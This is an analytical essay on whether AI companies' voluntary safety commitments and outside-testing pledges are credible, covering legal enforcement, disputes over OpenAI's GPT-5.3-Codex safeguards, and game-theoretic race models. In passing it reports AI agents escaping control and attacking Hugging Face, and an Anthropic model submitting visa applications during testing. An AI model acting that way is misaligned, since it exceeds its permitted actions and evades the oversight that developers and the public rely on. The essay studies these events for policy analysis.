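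The best-documented dispute concerns OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, also from February 2026. OpenAI said in the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that this was its first launch treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards", though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the safeguards for such a model include protections against the model behaving deceptively or sabotaging safety work. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without these protections and had therefore broken California's SB 53.

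OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity ability with the ability to work alone for long periods, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". Gallagher reports that OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure the second ability. Gallagher also reports that both Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, thought the original wording was clear.

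Whatever the text meant, I find OpenAI's reading hard to accept because of the incentives it creates. A safeguard that applies only when a model has an ability the company can't measure may never apply. But no outside body had the authority to settle the question before the launch, so OpenAI's interpretation prevailed.

The same type of safeguard came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections for models used at scale inside the company. The attack makes the subject of the February critics' complaint look much less like a technicality, though it involved different models and so doesn't prove that they were right about GPT-5.3-Codex.

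### Rewriting a promise before it falls due

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the central commitment of its earlier scaling policies from the third version, which was to pause development if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained in remarks quoted by Gallagher that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept going. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments by itself while competitors were "blazing ahead".

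Karnofsky's point is serious. A rule that heavily penalizes honesty will tend to produce convenient test results, and a company that admits it won't pause informs listeners better than one that quietly stops finding reasons to pause. But the change removed the most demanding, and therefore most informative, part of the promise. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

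Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. OpenAI at least disclosed this exception in advance, but a single rival's release is enough to allow an adjustment. If each of four rivals has a 20% chance of releasing such a system in a given year, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does is 59%.

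Revising a promise matters because people will probably punish it less than a plain breach. In the earlier example, a loss of 40 kept a careless developer from making the promise. Suppose the developer can instead revise the promise as soon as it expects a test to go badly, and loses only 15 in goodwill by doing so. It would revise 60% of the time, so it would lose 11 on average, including the fee of 2. It gains 20 from being trusted, so it would make the promise after all.

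A company could close this gap by saying that any change to its rules will apply only to models it starts training after it announces the change. It could then still correct a bad rule, but it couldn't use the correction to clear a model it was about to launch.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

A voluntary promise can have legal force if the company used it to sell something, wrote it into a document that the law covers, or made it to investors. Nobody can sue a company simply for disappointing the public.

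The first way a company could be penalized for breaking a promise is under the law on deceptive practices. Suppose a developer tells hospitals that outside experts test every model before release, then sells them one that no outsider has tested. A regulator could argue that the statement was false and that it influenced the hospitals' decision to buy. The case would be much weaker if the developer had said only that it "aims to" arrange outside tests, or had announced a change of plan before the sale. Precise wording makes a promise more informative but also exposes the company to more legal risk, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vaguer wording.

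The Federal Trade Commission enforces the national version of this law. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). The agency had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News (*FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). By mid-October it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic (Washenko, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, 2026).

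Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), a digest of the news coverage, adds that the inquiry concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and that the FTC planned to ask METR for information too. If regulators can get an evaluator's records, a developer that lets evaluators in also creates evidence about whether its public statements were true, which is a greater risk for a careless developer. As the digest points out, an investigation isn't a finding of wrongdoing. FTC cases can lead to civil penalties, but for a first deceptive statement the agency usually gets an order, and can fine the company only if it later breaks the order.

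California's SB 53 is more direct, because it penalises a large developer for not following its own published framework. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about the developer's compliance with its framework (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*), so a false claim of outside testing could break the law.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. OpenAI might have used that exemption to defend what it said about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it would not excuse a failure to follow the framework itself. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*,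 so a watchdog like the Midas Project can complain but can't sue for the penalty.

The law also lets the company decide what goes in its framework. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could write that it does almost nothing about these risks. ARI expects that, without outside verification, the law would be enforced only in fairly egregious cases.

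Anthropic's behaviour partly supports this. Just before SB 53 took effect, Gallagher writes, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the new law. The framework sets out levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The more detailed scaling policy remained voluntary. Any company's lawyers might advise keeping the two documents separate, and Anthropic had publicly supported SB 53. Still, SB 53 doesn't make a promise in the scaling policy legally binding if the company has given the state a different document.

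Securities law applies once a company sells shares to the public, as Anthropic has since November 2026. Investors can sue over an important false statement in the sale documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, they generally have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they lost money when the truth came out. If a listed developer said that an evaluator had cleared its new model, the evaluator denied it and the shares fell, investors would have some of the evidence they need for a case.

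Securities claims could involve far larger sums than penalties under SB 53. For a company worth $1 trillion, a 1% fall in the share price is $10 billion, or ten thousand times the maximum penalty for one violation. But securities law compensates investors, who may profit from a broken safety promise. If a developer skips a test, launches early and makes more money, its shareholders have no losses to recover, even if the public is in greater danger.

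| Law | What would bring a testing promise under it | What the company could lose | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | The promise misled customers | A binding order, then fines for breaking it | Investigation and subpoenas, no finding |
| California's unfair competition law | The promise misled the public, or the company broke another law | $2,500 per violation, profits, restitution and court orders | State lawsuit against OpenAI, no ruling |
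| SB 53 | The company broke its published framework or misled people about it | Up to $1 million per violation | A watchdog's accusation against OpenAI, no publicly known penalty |
| Securities law | The promise misled people who bought shares | Investors' losses | Anthropic listed for about two weeks, no publicly known case over testing |

### California's case against OpenAI

The lawsuit in the table is the most serious attempt so far to hold a developer legally responsible for what it said about safety. Before the suit, on 4 August 2026, a group of state attorneys general warned OpenAI in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws, and asked it to preserve its records. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack two weeks earlier.

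California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

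OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

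The penalty depends on how a court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, for every violation of the unfair competition law. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

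A court order might matter more than the money. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the practices he objects to. If the judge barred the company from running certain tests until it had adequate safeguards, the order would be close to a binding delay, which OpenAI could break only by defying the court.

Only the deception claims count as a cost of breaking a promise, because only they depend on OpenAI's assurances about safety. Bonta also calls the company's conduct a public nuisance, but he could have made that claim even if it had said nothing about safety. The assurances mostly concerned OpenAI's own monitoring, so even a complete victory for California would leave open how courts would treat a broken promise of outside testing.

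Florida has also sued OpenAI, and its chief executive personally, accusing them of hiding ChatGPT's risks from the public, including children (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). That case too is about what the company said about its product, and outside testing is at most a minor part of it.

In February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and no penalty is publicly known to have followed. The Hugging Face attack in July led to the California suit within four months. If officials act mainly after visible harm, as this timing may suggest, a developer that breaks a promise will usually escape punishment unless something goes wrong. Suppose one breach in ten leads to an incident that brings a penalty. The penalty in the earlier example would then have to exceed 300, ten times the usual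 threshold, to keep a careless developer from promising.

### Customers, staff and investors

Companies might still lose business when they break or rewrite promises, and nobody seems to have measured this well. Public signs suggest the losses were small. After Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, Gallagher cited reports that its revenue was approaching an annual rate of $20 billion, and its shares sold well that November. OpenAI was valued at $730 billion around the time of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Either company might have grown faster if it had kept to its original wording, but a large loss of customers would have been hard to hide.

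Customers may not know about these disputes. A business choosing a coding model can compare prices and performance in an afternoon. To find out whether OpenAI had applied the right safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, it would have had to compare a system card with a separate framework and then take a side in an argument about wording.

Staff are well placed to notice a broken promise, and replacing them is expensive. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows that researchers sometimes leave over safety, but he complained of recklessness in general, and one departure can't show that staff punish a company for breaking a particular promise. Amodei's theory of the race to the top relies on recruits caring about safety, so a record of why researchers turned down or left each developer would be valuable evidence.

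### Whether the loss is large enough to deter

The legal penalties look too small. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. With revenue of $20 billion a year, Anthropic would take in that much in about 26 minutes.

It is fairer to compare the penalty for breaking a promise with the cost of keeping it. Suppose a new model would add $2 billion a year to a developer's revenue, and a test finds a fault that takes six weeks to fix. Waiting would cost the developer about $230 million in sales. If it thinks there is a one in ten chance of being caught and punished for releasing the model anyway, the penalty would have to exceed $2.3 billion for waiting to be cheaper. A large securities case could reach that level, as could penalties in California if violations were counted generously. Neither has happened yet, so a developer deciding today would have to guess how large the penalty might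 be.

Even so, companies sometimes delay a release. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI delayed its newest model in late September over safety concerns. By then, the Hugging Face attack had already happened and OpenAI had received the letter from the attorneys general. It may have feared a second incident, or it may just have been careful.

Given this record, the careless developer in the example would probably make the promise. The known losses from breaking a promise have been small, a company can often rewrite its promise before breaking it, and the largest legal threats depend on an accident or court case that may never happen. The California suit could change that, and it may already be making companies more cautious.

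Large customers could raise the cost of breaking a promise without waiting for a court. A hospital group or a bank could write the promised test into its contract, name the evaluator, and keep the right to cancel if the developer releases a model early. In the example of the six-week delay, waiting would be worthwhile for the developer if such customers together brought in $300 million of profit and it believed that more than about three-quarters of that business would leave.

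## Whether rivals have reason to match the promise

A hospital that cancels its contract over a broken promise still needs a model, and it gains little by switching if every other developer offers even less testing. Rivals' choices therefore affect how much a developer can lose by breaking its promise, and whether the promise was worth making.

Rivals can match a promise in name, by copying the words, or in substance, by taking on the same obligations. OpenAI's chief executive matched Anthropic's September 2026 pledge in name within hours, but OpenAI took another nine weeks to announce a pilot that matched part of the substance.

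### A rival's three choices

Suppose one developer already accepts outside testing with a binding delay, and a rival has to decide how to respond. If listeners think the rival offers less, it loses 10 in customers and recruits. As in the earlier example, matching the promise in substance loses a careful rival 7 and a careless one 32. Copying only the words loses either rival 1. The table gives the rival's total loss.

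| Rival's choice | Careful rival, listeners can tell words from substance | Careless rival, listeners can tell | Careful rival, listeners can't tell | Careless rival, listeners can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Copy the words | 11 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Match in substance | 7 | 32 | 7 | 32 |

If listeners can tell the difference, the careful rival matches the promise in substance, because it would lose 7 by matching and 10 by not matching. The careless rival does nothing. Listeners can then work out which type each rival is, so they also learn about a company's competitors from its credible promise. The first developer no longer has an advantage over the careful rival, but it has no reason to cut back, because doing so would save it 7 and lose it 10.

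If listeners can't tell whether a developer keeps its promise, both rivals will make the same promise without testing. The first developer then pays 7 for the same reputation that its rivals get for 1. It could save 6 by dropping the testing while still advertising the promise. Unless it values the testing for some other reason, it will probably do so, and all three developers will then be promising tests that none of them runs.

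Most real cases lie in between. Suppose listeners sometimes notice that a promise is empty, and a company they catch loses the same 10 as one that never promised. The careful rival will make the promise and keep it if the chance of getting caught is above 60%, but the careless one will make an empty promise as long as that chance is below 90%. At 75%, a listener who was initially 50% confident that a rival is careful can be 80% confident after hearing its promise and nothing against it.

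Listeners can improve on this by punishing an empty promise more harshly than silence. If the penalty for getting caught rises from 10 to 20, the two thresholds fall to 30% and 45%.

The loss of 10 is the least certain number here. If it were 5, even the careful rival would do nothing, and Amodei's race to the top would never start. The loss probably grows as more companies match, because customers who dislike a company that hasn't matched have more alternatives. But the loss would have to exceed 32 to make a careless rival match in substance, and customers and recruits alone may never impose a loss that large.

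### Voluntary commitments in a model of the race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models what happens when competitors can promise each other to be safe. Two teams race for a large prize. A team that takes precautions pays a small cost each round and advances at normal speed. A team that skips them avoids that cost and advances faster, but if it wins, a disaster may wipe out everything it has gained.

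The outcome depends on how likely that disaster is. Suppose skipping precautions makes a team one and a half times as fast. If the chance of disaster is below one-third, the teams do better on average by skipping them. If it is above about 78%, they take precautions without outside pressure. Between those figures, both teams would be better off if both took precautions, but competition pushes them not to.

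Han and colleagues then let the teams make a pact before they start. The pact applies only if both agree to it, and if a team breaks it, either its competitor or an outside institution slows it down as punishment. Teams can refuse the pact without punishment. The researchers simulated a population of 100 players who tend to copy whichever strategy has done best.

In much of the middle range, the players who did best agreed to the pact, kept it and punished anyone who broke it. This strategy worked well when punishing slowed the punisher much less than it slowed the cheat. When it slowed both equally, some players who agreed to the pact and then broke it survived. Punishment by an outside institution produced similar results, though Han and colleagues found that these were weaker in the middle range when the penalty was halved.

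The surviving cheats resemble the careless rival that copies the wording of the promise. Keeping them out requires others who can punish them without losing much themselves, and it isn't obvious who could do this to an AI developer. Anthropic, for example, can't slow OpenAI down. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation, but this works only if customers and recruits care enough to act.

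The model also assumes that each team can see when the other has broken the pact. AI developers usually can't see how a competitor trains and tests its models, although embedded evaluators might be able to tell them whether the competitor is keeping its word. In the model, a disaster hurts only the team that took the risk. A real one could hurt everyone, which gives companies less reason to be careful than the model assumes.

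People in a similar race seem to pay close attention to what their opponents do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played in pairs. In each round, a player could advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe choices raised the player's risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

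The two researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices, but their opponents' behaviour did. In one fitted model, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks.

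Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their main predictions had failed, so the patterns need testing in a new experiment. If companies react in the same way, a careful leader could make its rivals more careful, as Amodei hopes, but the companies furthest behind would be the least likely to follow.

### Warnings that rivals distrust or exploit

Evaluators who work inside a developer will sometimes find evidence of danger. This evidence gives rivals a reason to be more careful if they take it seriously, but they may suspect that the developer is exaggerating to slow them down.

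*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, addresses this suspicion. It describes two competing developers, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. In one result, both developers fear losing their place in the race, so they set their thresholds for action too high and fail to act together even on compelling warnings. In another, a developer that selects its evidence to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in everything it shares. A warning is most credible only when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

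An evaluator might do some of that verifying. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a danger is real. It expects the leading developer to warn every time if the danger is real, and half the time if it isn't, because a general slowdown would protect the developer's lead. A warning then raises the rival's confidence to only 46%. If the rival trusts an evaluator to confirm all real dangers and only one in ten false alarms, a confirmed warning would raise its confidence to about 90%. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so OpenAI has some basis for judging how reliable METR's findings about Anthropic are.

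Rivals may believe a warning and speed up because of it. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a developer that has proof of a danger and can publish it to help others protect themselves. Advanced projects are more likely to produce dangerous findings, so a rival may infer that the developer is ahead and try to catch up. The most advanced developers lose the most when this happens, and they withhold their findings more often.

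Suppose 60% of the developers that find a danger are advanced, and the rival speeds up only if it is at least 40% sure that a warning came from an advanced developer. If the rival speeds up, an advanced developer loses 20 and any other developer loses 10. Publishing a warning brings a developer 14, minus an amount equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 50. By Ding's formulas, developers publish 12% of the dangers they find, and the rival speeds up after half of the warnings. If a government then rewards warnings, raising the 14 to 21, developers publish 18% of the dangers, but the rival speeds up after three-quarters of the warnings.

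In Ding's model, warnings still reduce the overall risk of an accident if the developer publishes them only to prevent one. This is no longer guaranteed if the developer gets some other reward for publishing. That is a problem for the race to the top, which relies on customers and recruits rewarding openness. To look responsible, a company might publish a finding that does little to help anyone defend themselves but still provokes its rivals. Ding finds that adding a confidential channel can greatly reduce the chance that each public warning sets off a chase.

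When METR told the public in its November assessment that Anthropic might have crossed its threshold, it also told competitors how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Competitors could respond by inviting METR to assess their models too, or by buying more computing power.

Developers react quickly to signs that others are ahead. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Ding also recalls that after Anthropic warned in April about the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, Altman called its presentation of the model "fear-based marketing". But Ding says public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

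How a rival reacts may depend on how close the companies are. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a paper by economists and a political scientist at UCLA, finds that competitors who learn they are far apart compete less, while those who learn they are close may cut corners to win. This suggests that a report like METR's would do the most harm among companies that are nearly level. However, players who had fallen behind in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment took more risks, which is a reason to doubt this.

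### Altman's promise and the White House accord

Within hours of Anthropic's pledge on 12 September, Altman and Elon Musk both expressed support and said they were willing to meet Amodei, according to Ough's *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (2026). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, adds that Altman called the plan for evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He also said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety.

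This promise cost OpenAI very little at the time, and a careless company could have made it too. But Altman promised "employee-like access", which gave outsiders a standard to hold him to. They also had reason to watch closely because, as Ough points out, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" unit in 2023 to work on controlling very capable AI, and dissolved it within a year.

The White House accord started separately. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (2026) draws on reports by Semafor and Politico, which trace the idea to a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent round a draft. Huang helped win support for it among the guests before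 President Trump's lunch on 29 September.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that, besides the internal controls, external auditor and board committee, the six companies agreed to set up an internal team to check that the controls work. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But the accord set no penalties or timeline, as The Next Web notes.

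A company that writes the shared promise can make sure that it is able to keep it, though the company's motives don't show whether the promise is a good one. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree to. Amodei used the same words, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), while David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

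An easy shared promise can weaken rivals' reason to match a demanding one. Suppose a company without embedded evaluators loses 10, but signing the accord satisfies enough customers and officials to cut that loss to 5. Signing costs 1, so the company's total loss is 6. Matching Anthropic's pledge in substance would cost even a careful rival 7, so the rival signs the accord and does no more. Without the accord, it would have let the evaluators in, because keeping them out would have cost it 10.

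### The pilot and the December deadlines

The White House put officials in charge of following up. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The commission was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, so both had a reason to stay on good terms with the task force. A new incident prompted the task force's first action. According to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

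The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it until 12 February to decide how the government should handle AI. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". They set up a working group on the accord and planned a system for reporting incidents, but did not discuss any new laws, according to The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

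OpenAI announced its pilot with four evaluators on 16 November, the day California sued it over the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but he thought the pilot clearly fell short of what Altman had promised in September. OpenAI presented the pilot as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord, which Mowshowitz found plausible, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He feared that OpenAI was backing away from that stronger promise, but hoped the company would use the pilot as a step toward keeping it.

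OpenAI may have had good reasons to start with narrower access, since it was setting up four projects at once. But the accord gave OpenAI a weaker promise that it could truthfully say it was keeping.

Dates were added to the accord on 3 December. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists what the six companies agreed to at a meeting with the task force, which The Jerusalem Post also reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

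| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor can see and when it must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must be working |
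| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How demanding the standards must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | Whether the meeting must take place |

Outsiders will be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor, if it names one. This is an improvement on September, when a company could have put the task off indefinitely. But hiring an auditor is little harder for a careless company than for a careful one, since neither has to let the auditor finish by a set date.

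The order of the dates is also odd. The auditors could start a month before the companies have to set the standards the auditors are supposed to check, and the board committees could meet to review compliance before any auditor has reported. Companies may sensibly want an auditor's advice on the standards, but an auditor that helps write a standard will find it harder to criticise later.

### What the other companies did

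Eight American companies had a clear opportunity to match Anthropic's pledge or sign the accord, and they went different distances.

| Company | Response to Anthropic's pledge | White House accord | Embedded evaluators by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Made the pledge | Signed | Six METR employees |
| OpenAI | Altman promised the same access | Signed | Four organisations, with narrower access |
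| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk expressed support | Signed | None widely known |
| Google, Meta and Nvidia | No matching promise widely known | Signed | None widely known |
| Microsoft and Amazon | No matching promise widely known | Did not sign | None widely known |

Google and Meta had already let METR examine their internal models in early 2026, but neither seems to have promised evaluators a permanent place inside the company. Musk praised the idea and signed the accord, but doesn't seem to have named anyone who will work inside his company. That is closer to what the example predicts for a careless rival, or for a careful one that thinks nobody is checking.

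It is harder to explain why Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, both attended the lunch, as The Next Web reported. Their companies may have objected to the text, or thought it was meant for others. Microsoft had already agreed in May to let the US government test early versions of its models. Neither company seems to have suffered visible harm from staying out, which suggests that the loss from not matching the accord was small, at least for them.

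No Chinese company signed the accord, and it isn't clear whether any Chinese developer responded to the September pledges. One Chinese developer, Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, so American and Chinese companies can make the same promise. Washington has shown little interest in arranging a shared promise. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety despite* (2026) reported on 2 October that the president had turned down calls for cooperation.

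American developers could use this as a reason to do less, but Chinese competition is a better argument against a binding delay than against embedded evaluators. In the earlier example, a rival's restraint mattered because without it, waiting for test results would put a developer at a disadvantage. Embedding evaluators doesn't delay a release.

### Why OpenAI followed

The simplest explanation for Altman's promise is that he was responding to Anthropic's pledge. He made the promise within hours of the pledge, offered the same kind of access and said that OpenAI was following Anthropic's example. OpenAI had not had time to lose customers or recruits, but he could have expected to lose them. OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from investors that month, according to Basu, and some of them may have asked why a competitor would let inspectors in when OpenAI would not.

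But the Hugging Face attack had given OpenAI its own reason to invite evaluators. Suppose that after the attack, the chance of OpenAI bringing in embedded evaluators by the end of the year was 50% without Anthropic's pledge and 90% with it. Given that OpenAI did bring them in, the chance that the pledge made the difference would be only 44%.

The attack alone may not have given OpenAI enough reason to match the promise. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes almost everything, and finds that a limited disaster does little to slow the race unless it changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose. The disaster could speed up the race if each competitor trusts itself more than its rival. On this view, the attack would have influenced OpenAI mainly through what followed, such as the warning from state attorneys general in August.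 The argument is less convincing for outside testing, because OpenAI could accept testing without slowing down much, and it might help the company avoid another attack.

Staff and politicians were adding to the pressure. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, and former colleagues repeated his warnings. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the following week, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The midterm elections were weeks away. Ough suggested that Amodei's proposal might last longer than earlier safety initiatives because it could keep legislators from regulating the companies. Avoiding regulation would have been just as strong a motive for OpenAI, and it would have given a careless company as much reason to make the promise as a careful one.

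White House influence can't easily explain Altman's promise, which came 17 days before the president's accord. It explains much better what Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX did, since all four signed the accord and none seems to have matched Anthropic's promise. It may also explain the form of OpenAI's pilot, because once the accord existed, OpenAI could satisfy the administration with less access than Altman had promised the public.

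Anthropic's pledge probably determined what Altman said and when he said it, while the attack and the political pressure made it hard for him to say nothing. It is less clear what led OpenAI to sign agreements with four evaluators, because by November the company had been under all of these pressures for weeks.

A single episode can't separate the effects of causes that occurred together. It also provides no estimate of the loss from not matching, the 10 in the example, because nobody has shown that OpenAI lost staff or customers over the gap between Altman's promise and the pilot. It is better evidence that outsiders can tell when a company's actions fall short of its words. They could do so within days in this case because Altman's wording was specific and Transluce had said publicly that its own access fell short of it. Musk expressed support only in general terms, which gave critics much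 less to compare.

The next few months should help distinguish between the explanations. If the White House was the main cause, Google, Meta and SpaceX will hire auditors by 31 December and give them little more than the accord requires, and interest will fade after the task force finishes in February. If companies are really competing for recruits and customers, OpenAI should widen its evaluators' access when Apollo's four-month pilot ends around March, even if no official asks it to.
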